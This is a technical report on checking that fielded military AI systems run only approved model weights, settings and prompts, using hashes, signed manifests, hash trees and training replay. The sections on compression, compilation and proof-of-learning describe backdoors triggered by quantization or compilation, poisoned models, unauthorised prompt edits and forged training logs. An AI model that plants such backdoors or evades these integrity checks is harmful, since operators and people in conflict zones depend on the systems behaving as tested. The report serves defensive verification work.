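# Verifying that fielded military systems run only approved model weights and configurations

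## What has to be proved, and to whom

Verifying a fielded military AI system means establishing that the version running in service, on a drone, a missile battery or a command computer, is the version that the responsible authority tested and approved. The two can easily differ. Testers examine one copy of the software over weeks or months, in a laboratory or on a range, and the copy on a fielded drone may have been changed since then by updates, repairs, repackaging for a smaller chip, or tampering.

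Verification gets harder as fleets grow. The United States plans to put its scattered drone efforts under one Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Approved versions may also be replaced quickly, since the Pentagon's directives of January 2026 include a "30-day AI Model Parity" requirement (Courtney, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Some of the software to check may run outside the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the programs that fuse sensor feeds and select targets as a weapon system in their own right.

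### Weights, configurations, hashes and signatures

Most of these systems contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training process adjusts them, over many rounds, until the network gives good answers on its training examples, and the developer then saves them as a file that any number of machines can load. Opening that file tells an engineer almost nothing. Google (2025) describes a model as "an uninspectable collection of weights", which is why an attacker who alters one can do real damage without leaving anything for a reader to notice. Jan Ernst of Latent AI, a company that fits models onto small devices, gave much the same account to Tzoumas (2026), in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*: engineers can only probe a model with tests and hope that the tests are representative.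 (Latent AI hosts that white paper and its staff supply many of the interviews, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.)

A system's behavior depends on more than its model weights. In a drone, for example, one program prepares the camera image, another turns the network's output into a decision, and a settings file holds values such as how confident the network must be before the drone marks an object as a vehicle. A system that uses a language model also has a prompt, a standing text of instructions. The approved configuration is the full set of weights, software, settings, prompts and data files that passed testing and approval together. The approving authority is the lawful official or body that decides which version a unit may use.

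Suppose an army has 400 drones, each with a 500 MB vision model and a small settings file. That model size is plausible because OWLv2, a Google object detector that Tzoumas considers a candidate for small hardware, has roughly 200 million weights, which would fill about 400 MB at two bytes each. At the same precision, the hypothetical model would have 250 million weights. Comparing every weight on every drone with its approved value would involve 200 GB of numbers that the person checking them could not interpret.

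A hash removes that labour. It is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the input. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) hashes the whole King James text of Genesis, 39,808 words, into one such line. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, and nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. Two hashes for each of the 400 drones in the example fleet take up 25.6 kilobytes, less than a small photograph.

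A manifest lists every file in an approved configuration with its hash. It has to cover the settings as well as the weights. If somebody lowers the confidence threshold on one drone from 0.9 to 0.6, the drone will mark far more objects as vehicles, but the hash of its weights will not change. A hash mismatch shows that a file changed but not whether the change matters, so a technician who re-saves the settings file with an extra blank line produces a mismatch that looks the same as one caused by sabotage.

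The comparison also depends on the manifest, because an intruder who can replace both the file and the manifest will pass every check. Digital signatures address this with two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature belongs to that exact manifest and came from the holder of the private key. There is no practical way to derive the private key from the public one, so an enemy who captures a drone carrying the public key can't use it to sign anything. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has published a signing format for civilian models that works this way, with one signature over a list of hashed files.

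### Identity, lineage and fitness

People who say that a weapon "runs the approved model" may mean any of three things. Identity is the claim that the running version is the approved one. Lineage is the claim that the approved version came from the training data, code and earlier model that its developer declared. Fitness is the claim that the approved version behaves acceptably. These claims need different evidence, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

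Cryptography can establish identity, meaning whether two sets of files are the same. A civilian research design, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), hashes a model's weights once at start-up, including the small add-on that adapts the base model. A remote checker then compares the result with the expected value to learn exactly which model gave the later answers. But a corrupted drone could store the approved hash as text, send it to anyone who asks, and run something else, so the checker has to be able to trust the hardware that computes the hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which proposes matching a model's hash at training, evaluation and deployment, estimated that the method was one to four years from feasibility, partly because it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

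The version of a model that testers examine may also differ from the version in the field. Before putting a model on a small device, engineers often fine-tune it (train it further on special data), alter its structure and quantize it (store its weights at lower precision to save space). Tzoumas describes the result as in effect a different model, even though it still does its job. If the testers examined the version from before these changes, no drone in the fleet will match it. The approving authority can insist on testing the compressed file itself, or it can accept the earlier tests and ask for a record of how one file became the other. The second option requires less testing, but the record shows only that the fielded file was derived from the tested one, and leaves open whether compression changed the model's behaviour.

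Cryptography helps establish a model's lineage but is not enough on its own. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a civilian prototype in which the platform that runs the training also records hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model, and signs the record. Anyone who later receives a model can check it against that record. The signature shows only what the platform recorded, so the check depends on trusting the platform, and the prototype signs all its records with a single key pair. The hash of a dataset also does not reveal whether the dataset contains doctored images. For treaty use, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign certificates of how a model was produced, but notes that a party may disguise the weights and data the certificates are meant to identify.

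Cryptography cannot show whether a model is fit for use. If the approved model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, verifying that 400 drones run it only confirms that all 400 have that fault. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025), who works at Scale AI, which builds such evaluations, says testers must ask whether "this specific AI system, in this specific context" performs lawfully. On that view, a single check before deployment is dangerously insufficient because opponents and surroundings change. Snow, for example, can make a drone unfit even if it runs exactly the approved weights.

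Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts military AI with missile treaties, under which inspectors told the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by its neutron signature. It argues that weights and code give no outward sign of whether a model will escalate a conflict. That seems right about fitness but too pessimistic about identity, because a hash distinguishes two models more sharply than any radiation detector distinguishes two missiles, provided the inspector can trust the device that computes it. Identity also matters for testing, since results from one tested copy apply to the other 399 drones only if those drones carry the same files.

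### The parties and what they ask

A developer wants to know which version was running when something went wrong, and whether the customer had altered it. A developer that licenses a model on conditions may also want proof that safeguards against particular uses were in place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists this among the claims worth verifying about a deployed model, and gives military use as an example. Governments worry that the developer, or someone else, will alter the model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires US agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that the country's forces depend on.

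The approving authority wants its decision to hold after it can no longer observe the system, but there may be more than one such authority. The US Department of Defense's AI cybersecurity guide (DoD, 2025) describes an official who authorises the computing layer that hosts a model and weighs the security risk, but who is not responsible for how well the model performs. The model gets no separate authorisation; its security assessment joins the host system's file. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, adds further requirements. Two offices may therefore each have approved "the system" and meant different lists of files.

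An operating unit has a narrower need. It needs a check that people who are not cryptographers can run before launch, that gives a quick yes or no, and that raises few false alarms, since each one grounds a working drone. Legislators and auditors need to know whether the checks happen across the whole force and what officials do about failures, but they don't need the weights themselves. Congress put part of this into law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), in AGORA's archive copy, orders a Pentagon-wide security policy that covers "model tampering". It also requires a report to Congress on current practice and its gaps.

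An allied buyer wants assurance that the delivered system matches the one it evaluated, and that the seller has not changed it since. The U.S. Army's *Beyond the Buzzwords*, an article on AI in foreign military sales, advises organisations to define correct data and system states before they deploy security tools. This is difficult for a buyer because the seller usually holds the definition.

A treaty inspector comes from a state that may be an adversary, so the host needs a way to give the inspector confirmation without revealing its secrets. Mittelsteadt proposes that an inspector examine the code once, hash it, and keep only the hash for comparison on the next visit, though no treaty currently works this way. The hash discloses none of the code, but anyone who already held a stolen copy could use it to confirm that the copy was genuine. Mittelsteadt's inspector mainly wants to determine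 whether AI controls certain functions, above all the use of force. The host could change the software as soon as the inspector leaves, so the inspector uses the hash to check that the original finding still applies.

### How a wrong version gets aboard

Careless maintenance can leave a drone running the wrong version without any attack. Suppose six of the 400 drones are in a repair depot when the fleet moves to a new version, and they return to service with the old one. The old files still carry a valid signature, so a drone that checks only the signature will accept them. Only a comparison with the current manifest shows the fault. DoD lists misconfiguration among the threats to deployed AI systems, along with model theft and deliberate attack. It also lists training that continues after deployment, which changes the weights without anyone loading a new file.

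An insider needs access to maintenance equipment or to the signing process. Signatures stop a technician who can only load files, but not someone who can get a bad file signed.

A compromised supplier has less access to any particular drone but is better placed to corrupt all of them. It can alter the model before the authority approves it, so every later hash check passes. Tzoumas describes a civilian version of this danger, in which someone retrains a public model on poisoned data and republishes it under a slightly different name, and nothing in the download process flags the difference. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its allied counterparts warn of hidden backdoors (behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears) and recommend a registry of verified model versions with hashes and signatures.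 A registry protects against substitution after registration. The defences against a backdoor already present at registration are testing and evidence of the model's lineage, and neither is complete.

An enemy who captures a drone can work on it for as long as they like. They may read the weights, or alter them and try to get the drone, or an imitation of it, accepted back into the fleet. They cannot sign the altered weights without the private key, so they must try to make the hardware skip the signature check.

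A commander may also bypass the approving authority. For example, the approved model keeps missing vehicles under a new kind of camouflage, an engineer in the unit has retrained one that does better, and people may die while the unit waits for approval. The unit sees using the retrained model as initiative, but to the authority it is what approval exists to prevent. A check that the unit both runs and reports on will not reveal the swap.

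### What is publicly known about current practice

No armed force appears to have published an account of checking the model weights inside its fielded weapons, or figures on how often they match the approved ones. Classified programmes may do such checks routinely. The closest public assessment is from Tzoumas, who finds that it is usually not possible today to rebuild an AI model for small devices and confirm that the version in the field is the version under review. That finding rests on interviews, many of them with one vendor's engineers, and not on a survey of weapons.

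American documents mostly show officials still setting the rules. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard testing methods, including methods for "conformity verification" of high-security AI systems. It does not define the phrase, and it allows for classified versions. The report that Congress ordered was due by 31 August 2026. Three weeks before the deadline, the Pentagon had not delivered it, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The report must go to the two armed services committees, but the law does not require its publication.

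The DoD guide offers the most specific clue. It covers weapons, does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, and lets each organisation choose among its recommended controls. The controls for the development stage include a family of integrity checks on software and models. The list for systems in use omits that family, though it includes a baseline configuration and an inventory of components. This omission does not show that fielded systems are exempt from integrity checks, since a weapon's general security requirements may include them anyway.

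## Recording exactly what was approved

The manifest records what was approved, and every later check compares a drone with it. It lists every file that affects how the system behaves, along with each file's hash. Once the manifest is complete, an engineer hashes the manifest itself. With SHA-256, this final hash is 32 bytes long and identifies the whole approved configuration, because a change to any file changes its hash in the manifest and therefore the hash of the manifest.

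The list needs each file's name and location beside its hash. Otherwise a technician could swap the day and night settings files without changing the set of hashes. The engineer also has to fix the order of the lines, since the same entries in another order give a different final hash. The check should fail if the drone holds a program or settings file that is not on the list, because software often reads an extra settings file when it finds one. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, note that the list in OpenSSF's format can also include datasets and tokenizers (files that tell a language model how to split up text).

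A minimal manifest for the example fleet might have the entries below. The last column shows which hashes would reveal the earlier threshold change from 0.90 to 0.60.

| Entry | What it controls | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model, 500 MB | What the network recognises, and with what confidence | Same |
| Settings file | The confidence needed to mark a vehicle | Different |
| Image-preparation program | Cropping, scaling and colour of the camera picture | Same |
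| Decision program | What the drone does with a marked vehicle | Same |
| Runtime library and driver | How the chip carries out the calculations | Same |
| The list as a whole | | Different |

Suppose the network examines 100 objects on one flight and scores 20 of them at 0.90 or above and 55 at 0.60 or above. Editing the threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 raises the number of marked vehicles from 20 to 55.

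### Files that people leave out

Engineers tend to hash only the weights. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a paper from Intel's research arm, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) object that current methods check the model file but not the libraries, drivers and other software it depends on.

Settings files are the easiest to overlook because they are small and people expect to edit them. A geofence, the boundary on a map that confines a drone or its attacks, may change with every mission. If the manifest held the boundary itself, each new mission would produce a mismatch. The manifest can instead hold the program that enforces the boundary and the outer limits within which a commander may draw it, with each mission's boundary kept in a separate signed record. Camera calibration poses a similar problem because each of the 400 drones has its own values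 and needs its own entry.

A prompt can change a language model's behaviour as thoroughly as new weights would. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process for such edits. Comparing the prompt's hash with that of the approved version would have revealed the change at once, which checking only the weights would not, provided that someone outside the group able to edit the prompt made the comparison.

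Adapters are small files of extra weights that adjust a larger base model for a special task. Since the base file stays the same, its hash cannot show whether an adapter is active, or which one. Spoczynski and Melara want a check that covers the base, the adapter and the link between them. Retrieval data, the documents that some systems search before a language model answers, also needs checking. A system that looks up vehicle recognition tables will give different answers if somebody replaces the tables.

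The manifest also needs to cover the code around the model. If the image-preparation program swaps red and blue, the approved network receives images unlike those it was trained on. Runtime libraries and drivers, which turn the network's arithmetic into instructions for the chip, change with routine software updates, and some smaller files depend on them. NVIDIA warns that calibration tables, which set the range of numbers for 8-bit compression, may not work across versions of its TensorRT software. A manifest that lists a calibration table without the TensorRT version is therefore incomplete.

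Engineers can find gaps in the manifest by wiping a test drone, loading only the files on the manifest, and repeating some of the approval tests. If the drone fails to start or gives different results, the manifest is missing something. Engineers can also log every file the system opens during a full test and compare the log with the manifest.

The test results belong in the record as well. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes tying statements about a civilian model to the hash of the exact file they describe, so that nobody can reuse them for another file with a similar name. The statements cover the training code, software packages, driver versions, any program code hidden inside the model file, and the evaluation results. The paper presents a design and a test plan but no results yet. The basic point doesn't depend on those results, because if a test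 report names "version 4" without a hash, an auditor cannot tell which file the testers had.

### Checking one piece with a hash tree

To check a 500 MB model against an ordinary hash, the device must read all 500 MB, and the result shows only whether the whole model matches. A hash tree lets the device check one part of the model on its own.

Cutting the file into 1 MB pieces and hashing each one gives 500 hashes, or 16,000 bytes. Adding 12 filler entries brings the total to 512, which can be halved evenly down to one. Joining the hashes in pairs and hashing each pair leaves 256, the next round leaves 128, and after nine rounds a single hash remains, called the root. The manifest needs to store only the root.

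To check piece number 200, an inspector needs the piece and one neighbouring hash from each round. The inspector hashes the piece, joins the result to its neighbour, hashes the pair, and repeats the last two steps for each remaining round. After nine rounds the result should equal the root. The nine neighbouring hashes, at 32 bytes each, total 288 bytes, which even a poor radio link can carry. The number of hashes grows slowly as the pieces shrink. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a civilian system for checking models and datasets, uses pieces of 8,192 bytes by default. At that size, the 500 MB model would have about 61,000 pieces, and checking one would take 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

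Retraining usually alters weights throughout the file, so checking a single piece would probably reveal it. But a saboteur who alters one weight changes only one of the 500 pieces, and an inspector who checks ten at random has a 2 percent chance of picking the altered one. The inspector has to choose the pieces, since corrupted software could otherwise offer only unaltered ones.

Trees also help with updates. If a new version changes one piece, the engineer recalculates ten hashes (the piece's own and the nine above it) rather than all of them. Gan and Ghodsi's method can also record a separate hash for each layer of a network, which shows where two versions differ. For an image model with 932 layers, this increased the record from 558 bytes to 294 KB, still only about a tenth of a percent of the model's size.

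The root of a hash tree differs from the ordinary hash of the same file, so the manifest has to record the hash method, the piece size and the filler rule. The same rules should produce the same hash on any type of chip. Gan and Ghodsi got identical hashes on four models of GPU, the type of graphics chip that runs most large neural networks.

### Compression

Engineers often compress a model after testing is finished. The 500 MB example model shrinks to 250 MB at eight bits per weight and to 125 MB at four bits. Each version has a hash unrelated to the others.

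Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to the nearest of a small set of permitted values. If those values are 0.01 apart, 0.226 and 0.234 both become 0.23. Many different full-precision models therefore round to the same compressed one, and the compressed version may not behave well even if the original does.

*Qu-ANTI-zation*, a 2021 paper, examined harmful behaviour that appears only after a user downloads a finished model and quantizes it, compressing it to fit a device. An attacker could make the compressed model useless, make it fail on chosen inputs, or give it a backdoor. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended such attacks to GGUF, a family of compressed formats used to run language models on ordinary computers. Across three models and nine formats, compressing models that looked benign at full precision raised the rate of insecure program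 code by as much as 88.7 percentage points, of planted content by 85.0 points and of refusals to harmless requests by 30.1 points. The attacks worked even though GGUF's rounding rules are more complicated than those targeted earlier.

The published experiment closest to military use is in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026). Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues tampered with two open translation models, then had them translate 1,000 invented English radio messages into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model confused friend and foe in the planted way. After compression to eight bits, one model inverted 56 percent of the friend-or-foe terms and the other 83 percent. At four bits, the figures were 82 and 85 percent. In one case, the full-precision output read "Target identified as allied, hold fire", while the compressed model's output identified the same target as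 an enemy.

The attacker in that study only has to publish the tampered model and wait for somebody to download and compress it, and needs no access to the military system afterwards. Knowing the compression method helps the attacker. In a separate set of runs, Dardini and colleagues prepared one of the models for 8-bit compression, and it inverted 84 percent of the terms when compressed that way. The rate fell to 46 percent under one 4-bit method and to about 5 percent under two others. "4-bit" is therefore too vague for a manifest, which should include the method and the version of the program that applied it.

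These results show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it would succeed in practice. The messages came from templates, which may have made the planted behaviour easier to learn. The models were small (about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights), and the researchers ran each experiment once. Compression also lowered the general translation scores, in one case from 22.9 to 17.2 on a 100-point scale, which a strict tester might have noticed.

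Image models, which are closer to the one on the example drones, show the same pattern. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes classifiers with a backdoor that stays inactive at 32 bits and works more than 90 percent of the time at eight. Compression can also reduce accuracy without an attacker, because rounding discards information. In the same experiment, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 83 percent at 32 bits to about 76 percent at four. An authority that approved the 32-bit version based on its accuracy would therefore overestimate the accuracy of a four-bit version in the field.

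### Compilation for a particular chip

Engineers usually also compile a model into a program for one kind of chip. NVIDIA's TensorRT produces a file called an engine. While building it, TensorRT times several ways of running each layer on the actual GPU and keeps the fastest. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* explains that other work on the GPU can disturb the timing, so two builds from the same model may use different methods. Different methods add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can slightly change the output. Once built, an engine gives the same output for the same input in the same software environment, with a few exceptions.

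If the drones build their own engines, one approved model could become up to 400 engine files with different hashes, leaving no single approved hash to compare them against. Engineers can instruct TensorRT to reuse recorded choices, which removes timing as a source of variation. They can also build the engine once and copy it to the fleet, but this only works on matching equipment. By default, an engine runs only on the type of device, operating system and TensorRT version that produced it. TensorRT can relax the device rule on some equipment, though not under JetPack, the software for NVIDIA's small Jetson boards, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*. Copying may also fail by accident. A user's post on NVIDIA's forum, *Tensor-RT rejects engine cache pre-built on same device type*, describes Jetson boards that rebuilt their engines even though the user had shipped ready-made ones.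 On a drone, that would replace a tested file with an untested one without any intruder being involved.

Compilation usually changes a model's behavior very little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compared image models before and after compilation by three widely used compilers. The outputs differed by less than a millionth, and the decisions never changed on 100 random test inputs per model.

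Yet Chen and colleagues also built models that exploit these tiny differences. Before compilation, the models ignored a chosen trigger, and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while decisions on ordinary inputs stayed the same. The attacker had to supply the model but did not need to alter the official compiler. The team then searched 100 of the most popular public models for inputs on which compilation alone would change the decision, and found some for 31 of them. The search began with inputs on which a model's top two answers were nearly tied, so a tiny difference could change the result, and finding such inputs is not evidence that anyone had sabotaged the 31 models.

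### Which form to test and hash

The authority should test and hash the file that the drone will actually load, after all compression and compilation. Dardini and colleagues note that testing the exact compressed models would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments. The behaviour showed up in ordinary messages, so testers didn't need to know a secret trigger.

The compiled models of Chen and colleagues are harder to catch because they misbehave only when the trigger appears. They would also pass tests of the final file unless the test pictures happened to include the trigger. Compiled files also tend to lack the high-level description of the network that would help an analyst examine it. An authority therefore has reason to examine the model before compilation and test it again afterwards. The manifest should list the hashes of both versions and mark which one the drone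 may run.

If drones would otherwise build their own engines, the authority has a few options, each with drawbacks. It can build one engine on a reference drone, test that file, copy it to the fleet and disable local building. NVIDIA recommends a similar approach for computers shared by several customers, with the engine built on a trusted machine and sent over a signed and checked channel. It warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source amounts to running untrusted program code, so even a buyer who cares little about the model's accuracy has a reason to check the file. This approach requires a separate engine, round of tests and manifest for each type of board in the fleet.

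Alternatively, each drone can build its own engine under supervision, then be tested and have the engine's hash recorded. That requires 400 test sessions, and more after every software update. The option that takes the least work is to record only the source model, compiler version and build settings. An inspector can then confirm that a drone's engine was built from the right inputs, but has no approved hash for the file the drone runs. For a weapon, the first option looks best because it leaves one tested file and one approved hash for each type of board.

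Repeated testing takes time, and DoD's (2025) guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular results. A precise manifest shows which files have changed since the last test, and so where new testing should start, although it does not make the old results apply to the new version.

### How long hashing takes

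Hashing time is hardly an obstacle for small models. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which took up 8.6 GB in their tests, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU), depending on the method. At the slowest rate, the 500 MB drone model would take about 1.5 seconds. A drone's processor might be ten times slower, but the resulting 15-second check before launch would still be tolerable.

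Larger models, such as those that might run in a command post, take longer. Spoczynski and Melara give these estimates:

| What is hashed | On a CPU | On a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 100 GB | Several minutes | Seconds |
| One model of nearly 1 TB | Tens of minutes | Seconds, under ideal conditions |
| 10,000 models of 50 GB each, in sequence | 50 to 100 hours | No figure given |

The estimates are not quite consistent. Hashing 10,000 models in 50 to 100 hours implies a rate of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, and at that rate a single 100 GB model would take about a minute or less. The estimates are good enough to show the scale of the problem, but an armed force would want to time its own equipment.

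GPUs are faster because they can hash many pieces of a tree at once, whereas an ordinary hash works through the file from beginning to end. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests, a GPU running their fastest design was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU, depending on the model and the hash method. The largest speedup came with SHA-3, a newer method. With SHA-256 the best result was about 52 times, on an A100 data-centre chip, because many modern CPUs have special instructions that speed up SHA-256. Memory also matters on a small board. One of their designs first copied the whole model into a second block of memory, which took another 8.6 GB for the largest model, while the fastest design needed only 54 MB extra.

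Slow checks also create security problems. Operators who have to wait several minutes at every restart will be tempted to rely on a saved result, which would miss any changes made since. Spoczynski and Melara also note that if the CPU checks the model and then passes it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection between the two chips, can alter the model after the check and before its use. Hashing the model on the GPU reduces this risk because it checks the copy that will run.

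### Why a hash cannot measure similarity

An inspector who finds a mismatch cannot tell from the hashes how different the two versions are. Whether a drone has one slightly altered weight or a completely different model, its SHA-256 hash will differ from the approved one in about 128 of 256 bits. Inspectors therefore cannot use these hashes to apply a rule such as "accept anything 95 percent similar."

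Cryptographic hashes are deliberately designed this way. If similar files had similar hashes, a forger could adjust a malicious file little by little to bring its hash closer to the approved one.

Separate hashes for files, layers or pieces help locate a change. They can show that only the settings file has changed, or that 3 of the 500 pieces differ. But the number of changed pieces doesn't reliably indicate the danger, because a few altered weights near the network's output may matter more than rounding differences throughout the file. To find out what a change does, engineers have to compare the contents directly and run both versions on the same tests. They can't do either if the authority kept only the hashes, so it needs to archive the approved files along with the manifest.

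## Tracing approved weights back to their training

An archived file and its hash identify the weights the authority approved, but they do not show whether the developer made them from the declared data and code. The most direct way to check is to repeat the training and compare the results, much as programmers rebuild a program from its source code to check the released copy. This is harder than it sounds for neural networks. Almost all the published work on it is civilian, and the experiments used ordinary language and image models.

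### What a training record must hold

At each step of training, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the errors and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce them. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and a training run may have dozens. To repeat the run, a second team has to start from the same weights and take the same steps in the same order.

Besides the code, software packages and drivers, Tan and colleagues would record hashes of the data, the rules for sampling from it, the settings, the random seeds, the type of chip and a hash of the logs. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices, such as the initial weights and how the data is shuffled.

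Recording the seed does not always fix the random choices made in training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could replay every step. The paper notes that one seed gives three different sequences of numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, and that standard data-loading software changes the order of the examples when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn's program instead calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. It sets the order of the data using only the seed and the file lists, so one machine can follow the same order as a cluster.

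The record also needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state. Common training methods keep running averages of past adjustments, and each checkpoint must include these as well as the weights so that a team can resume the run exactly. At the precision Donaghy and colleagues used, each weight takes two bytes and its two averages together take eight. A checkpoint of the 250-million-weight drone model would therefore take up 2.5 GB, and 1,000 of them would take up 2.5 TB, which a weapons programme can easily store.

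*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. The signature identifies the signer but does not reveal whether they lied about the training data.

### Why identical inputs can give different weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

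A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of processing units and combines their partial results. Different chips split the sum differently, and some programs add the parts in whatever order the units finish. The resulting rounding differences start in the last digit, but every training step builds on the one before. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced a vastly different final model. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but got fundamentally different models when they changed the type, even with the same software and seed. An auditor who repeats an honest run on a different type of GPU should therefore expect the hashes to differ.

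Making training exactly repeatable on the same equipment slows it only slightly. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a slowdown of 2 percent for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a training library that provides this repeatability. The technique also works for very large models, since *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end.

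Getting matching results from different chips takes more computation and storage. Srivastava and colleagues have the developer calculate in 64 bits and round each intermediate result to 32. The results then nearly always match, but when a value falls almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one chip may round up and the other down. The developer logs which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The logs took 18 to 96 MB per training step, depending on the model, though the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged decisions.

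Donaghy and colleagues force every chip to add in one fixed order. Rhyner and colleagues add without rounding, so the order doesn't affect the result. They train with 4-bit numbers, whose products are short enough for the chip's normal arithmetic to add exactly in most cases. Their software checks which sums qualify and uses slower, exact arithmetic for the rest.

| Method | Chips it covers | Model | Training time (ordinary training = 1) |
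|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 23 million and 117 million weights | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 1.61 billion weights | 5.2 to 6.8 |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 8 billion to 14 billion weights | 1.12 to 1.61 with larger inputs, up to 1.77 with smaller ones |

Rhyner and colleagues compared AMD and NVIDIA chips only on the 8-billion-weight model and for only 200 steps, far short of a full run. The states matched bit for bit, with much less overhead than Gensyn had needed a few months earlier.

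### Repeating the whole run

Once two machines can produce identical weights, an auditor can repeat the entire run and compare the final hash with the one in the manifest. If the hashes differ, the two sides need to find where their runs first diverged. Srivastava and colleagues have each side put the hashes of its checkpoints into a hash tree. The sides compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and repeat until they reach a single segment. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge needs to re-run only that segment to decide who is right.

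A disagreement does not prove fraud. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues note in *OpGuard* that bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt a long training run and go unnoticed until much later. An approving authority would want to know about these faults too.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 48 GPUs for 27.8 days, so a single GPU of the same type would need more than three and a half years to repeat the work at the same rate. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each replay a few of the 80,957 steps and check the results against the published hashes, so that together they cover the whole run. Relying on volunteers suits a public model. An armed force could instead divide the work among its own laboratories, but it would also have to examine the replay software, which Gensyn describes as proprietary.

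The vision model on the example drones is much smaller, so a full replay of its training is probably the best choice. A full replay leaves no unchecked steps where someone could hide a change.

### Re-running selected segments

An auditor without the resources to repeat a whole training run can repeat parts of it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed hashing the training batches into a tree and letting the auditor choose which stretches between checkpoints to re-run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed the version that most later researchers have built on or attacked.

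In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. The auditor loads a checkpoint, runs the steps that follow it and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next checkpoint. Because chips round differently, the auditor accepts any distance below a set tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that this tolerance must exceed the error in an honest re-run but stay well below the distance between two separately trained models. Jia and colleagues check the largest updates in each epoch because they expect a forger's errors to be easiest to see there.

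The tolerance turned out to be the weak point. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) observes that several different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented an early attack, and others followed. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the later work as showing that a forger can build a log that passes the check with less computing than honest training would take.

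A worse problem for tracing lineage is that a developer can falsify which training examples the log names. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes logs that name different examples from the ones the developer used, while the recorded updates stay almost the same. This requires only control of the log, which the developer always has. Jia and colleagues were mainly worried about a thief who claims a model someone else trained, but a military customer has more to fear from a developer who trained the model and left some of the data out of the log.

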